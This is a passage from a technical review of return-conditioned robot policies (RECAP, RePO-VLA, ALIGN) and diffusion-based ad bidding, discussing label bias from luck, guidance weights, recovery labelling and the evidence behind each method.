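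A strict threshold makes this worse. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3, the average return is 0.875 if the behaviour policy takes each action half the time. A winning gamble therefore gets an estimated advantage of 2.125, while the safe action gets 0.125. With a threshold of zero, a fifth of the positive examples are gambles. If only the top 10% of examples count as positive, all the positive examples are winning gambles, and the conditioned policy always gambles.

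An action's true advantage averages out this luck, but RECAP's estimate uses what actually happened in the window, so it removes only the luck that comes after it. During pretraining it removes even less, because the window then extends to the end of the episode.

### Aggressive movements

Amin and colleagues found that high guidance weights could push actions towards the edge of the range the model had learned, which can make the robot move too aggressively.

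For example, suppose a robot's recorded speeds have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the movements with a positive label have an average of 11 and the same standard deviation. With a guidance weight of 1, the model's average speed is 11. With a weight of 8, guidance multiplies the difference between the two averages by eight, so the model's average speed is 18, which only about three in 100,000 recorded movements exceeded.

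Amin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the threshold. Raising it changes which movements the model imitates, but all of them are still recorded movements. However, fewer examples then qualify, and a larger share of those may be lucky ones. The team used a guidance weight of 1 by default and about 1.5 to 2.5 where this helped.

### Recovering from mistakes

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to teach robots to recover from mistakes. A recording might show a robot dropping a towel and then picking it up. The movements that led to the drop get a label of 0 and the recovery gets 1. In attempts that fail completely, the label starts above 0 and falls towards 0 as the failure approaches. The robot always runs conditioned on a label of 1.

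The labels influenced the robot's behaviour but did not fully control it. In 30 towel-folding attempts with each label, the robot succeeded 22 times with a label of 1 and 14 times with a label of 0, the worst label.

Liufu and colleagues compared their method with a reproduction of RECAP, using the same original model and equal amounts of recovery data. Each method had 20 attempts under ordinary conditions and 20 in which a person disturbed the robot once.

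| Condition | RECAP reproduction | RePO-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 successes | 14 successes |
| Disturbed | 12 successes | 13 successes |

The methods did about equally well, and the researchers say the results don't show that either is better. The reproduction also left out RECAP's repeated data collection, an important part of the original method.

The benefit of quality labels depended on the amount of recovery data. With the smallest amount, the full method succeeded in 12 of 40 disturbed attempts, while an earlier stage that imitated successful demonstrations and recoveries without quality labels succeeded in 15. With four times as much data, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 ordinary towel-folding attempts with labels, compared with 2 of 10 using the same data without them.

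Liufu and colleagues also tested another model's progress estimates on recordings of failures and recoveries, and found that the estimates sometimes rose after a physical failure. A scene can still look partly complete after a mistake, so a label based on those estimates could reward the movements that caused the mistake.

### Are the labels accurate, and do they matter?

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in methods like RECAP. First, subtracting two imperfect predictions can amplify their errors, and a small error near the threshold can change the label. Second, a label that enters the model as text may have little effect, because it has to pass through the language network before it reaches the part that computes movements.

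The method, also called ALIGN, predicts the label directly from two camera observations 50 frames apart. It learns from the order and spacing of frames in ordinary demonstrations, where a later frame usually means more progress. It then uses adaptive normalisation to feed the label into every layer of the part that computes movements. Some newer Decision Transformers take in the return in a similar way.

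The table gives success rates over 30 attempts per task. All the policies were trained on the same mixture of ordinary demonstrations and recordings with many retries.

| Labels | How the label enters the model | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN | Every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

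The overall improvement is large, but with 30 attempts the size of each separate gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues say the results don't establish that better labels and a better way of using them each help independently.

They also compared the labels with human annotations, using a measure that combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of good frames labelled positive. On bowl stacking, ALIGN's labels scored 87.5% and the RECAP-style labels 82.5%. On key hanging, the scores were 89.9% and 88.5%. This measure is a weak test of whether the labels catch mistakes, because the annotations mark only the 20 or 30 frames after each mistake as bad, so most frames are probably good. On bowl stacking, labelling every frame good would score higher than 87.5% if more than 78% of the frames were good.

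The RECAP-style version may also differ from the original. It labelled about 71% of the good frames in bowl stacking as positive, whereas Amin and colleagues usually label 40% or less of their data as positive. The test is therefore weak evidence against RECAP itself.

Wang and colleagues' main results don't include a policy that imitates only the frames with positive labels, so it's unclear how much it helped the robot to also train on the bad movements with their labels.

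### Use outside the laboratory

Amin and colleagues ran their espresso robot for 13 hours straight and their laundry robot for more than two hours in a new home. Their box-folding robot assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robots can work for long periods, but none was a controlled comparison with another method.

Return conditioning has had a controlled test in online advertising, where a program bids for advertising space throughout the day within a budget set by the advertiser. *Generative Auto-bidding via Conditional Diffusion Modeling* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model to plan the bidding for the whole period, given a desired return. In a live test on Alibaba's advertising platform, the method increased the total value of sales by 2.81% and the return on advertising spending by 3.36%.

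Luck heavily affects bidding records, since a day may be cheap only because rival advertisers ran out of money. A live test accounts for this because the program has to bid against real rivals, and a lucky day may not happen again. The test measured commercial results directly, but higher sales don't necessarily mean that buyers were satisfied or that advertisers made more profit.

None of the robot studies raised the label's threshold step by step while people judged the results. This test would show whether stricter labels eventually make performance worse. It would be easy to add to RECAP, because people already judge every attempt. Researchers could train separate policies with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of movements labelled positive, then compare the value function's predictions with the human judgements for each policy.
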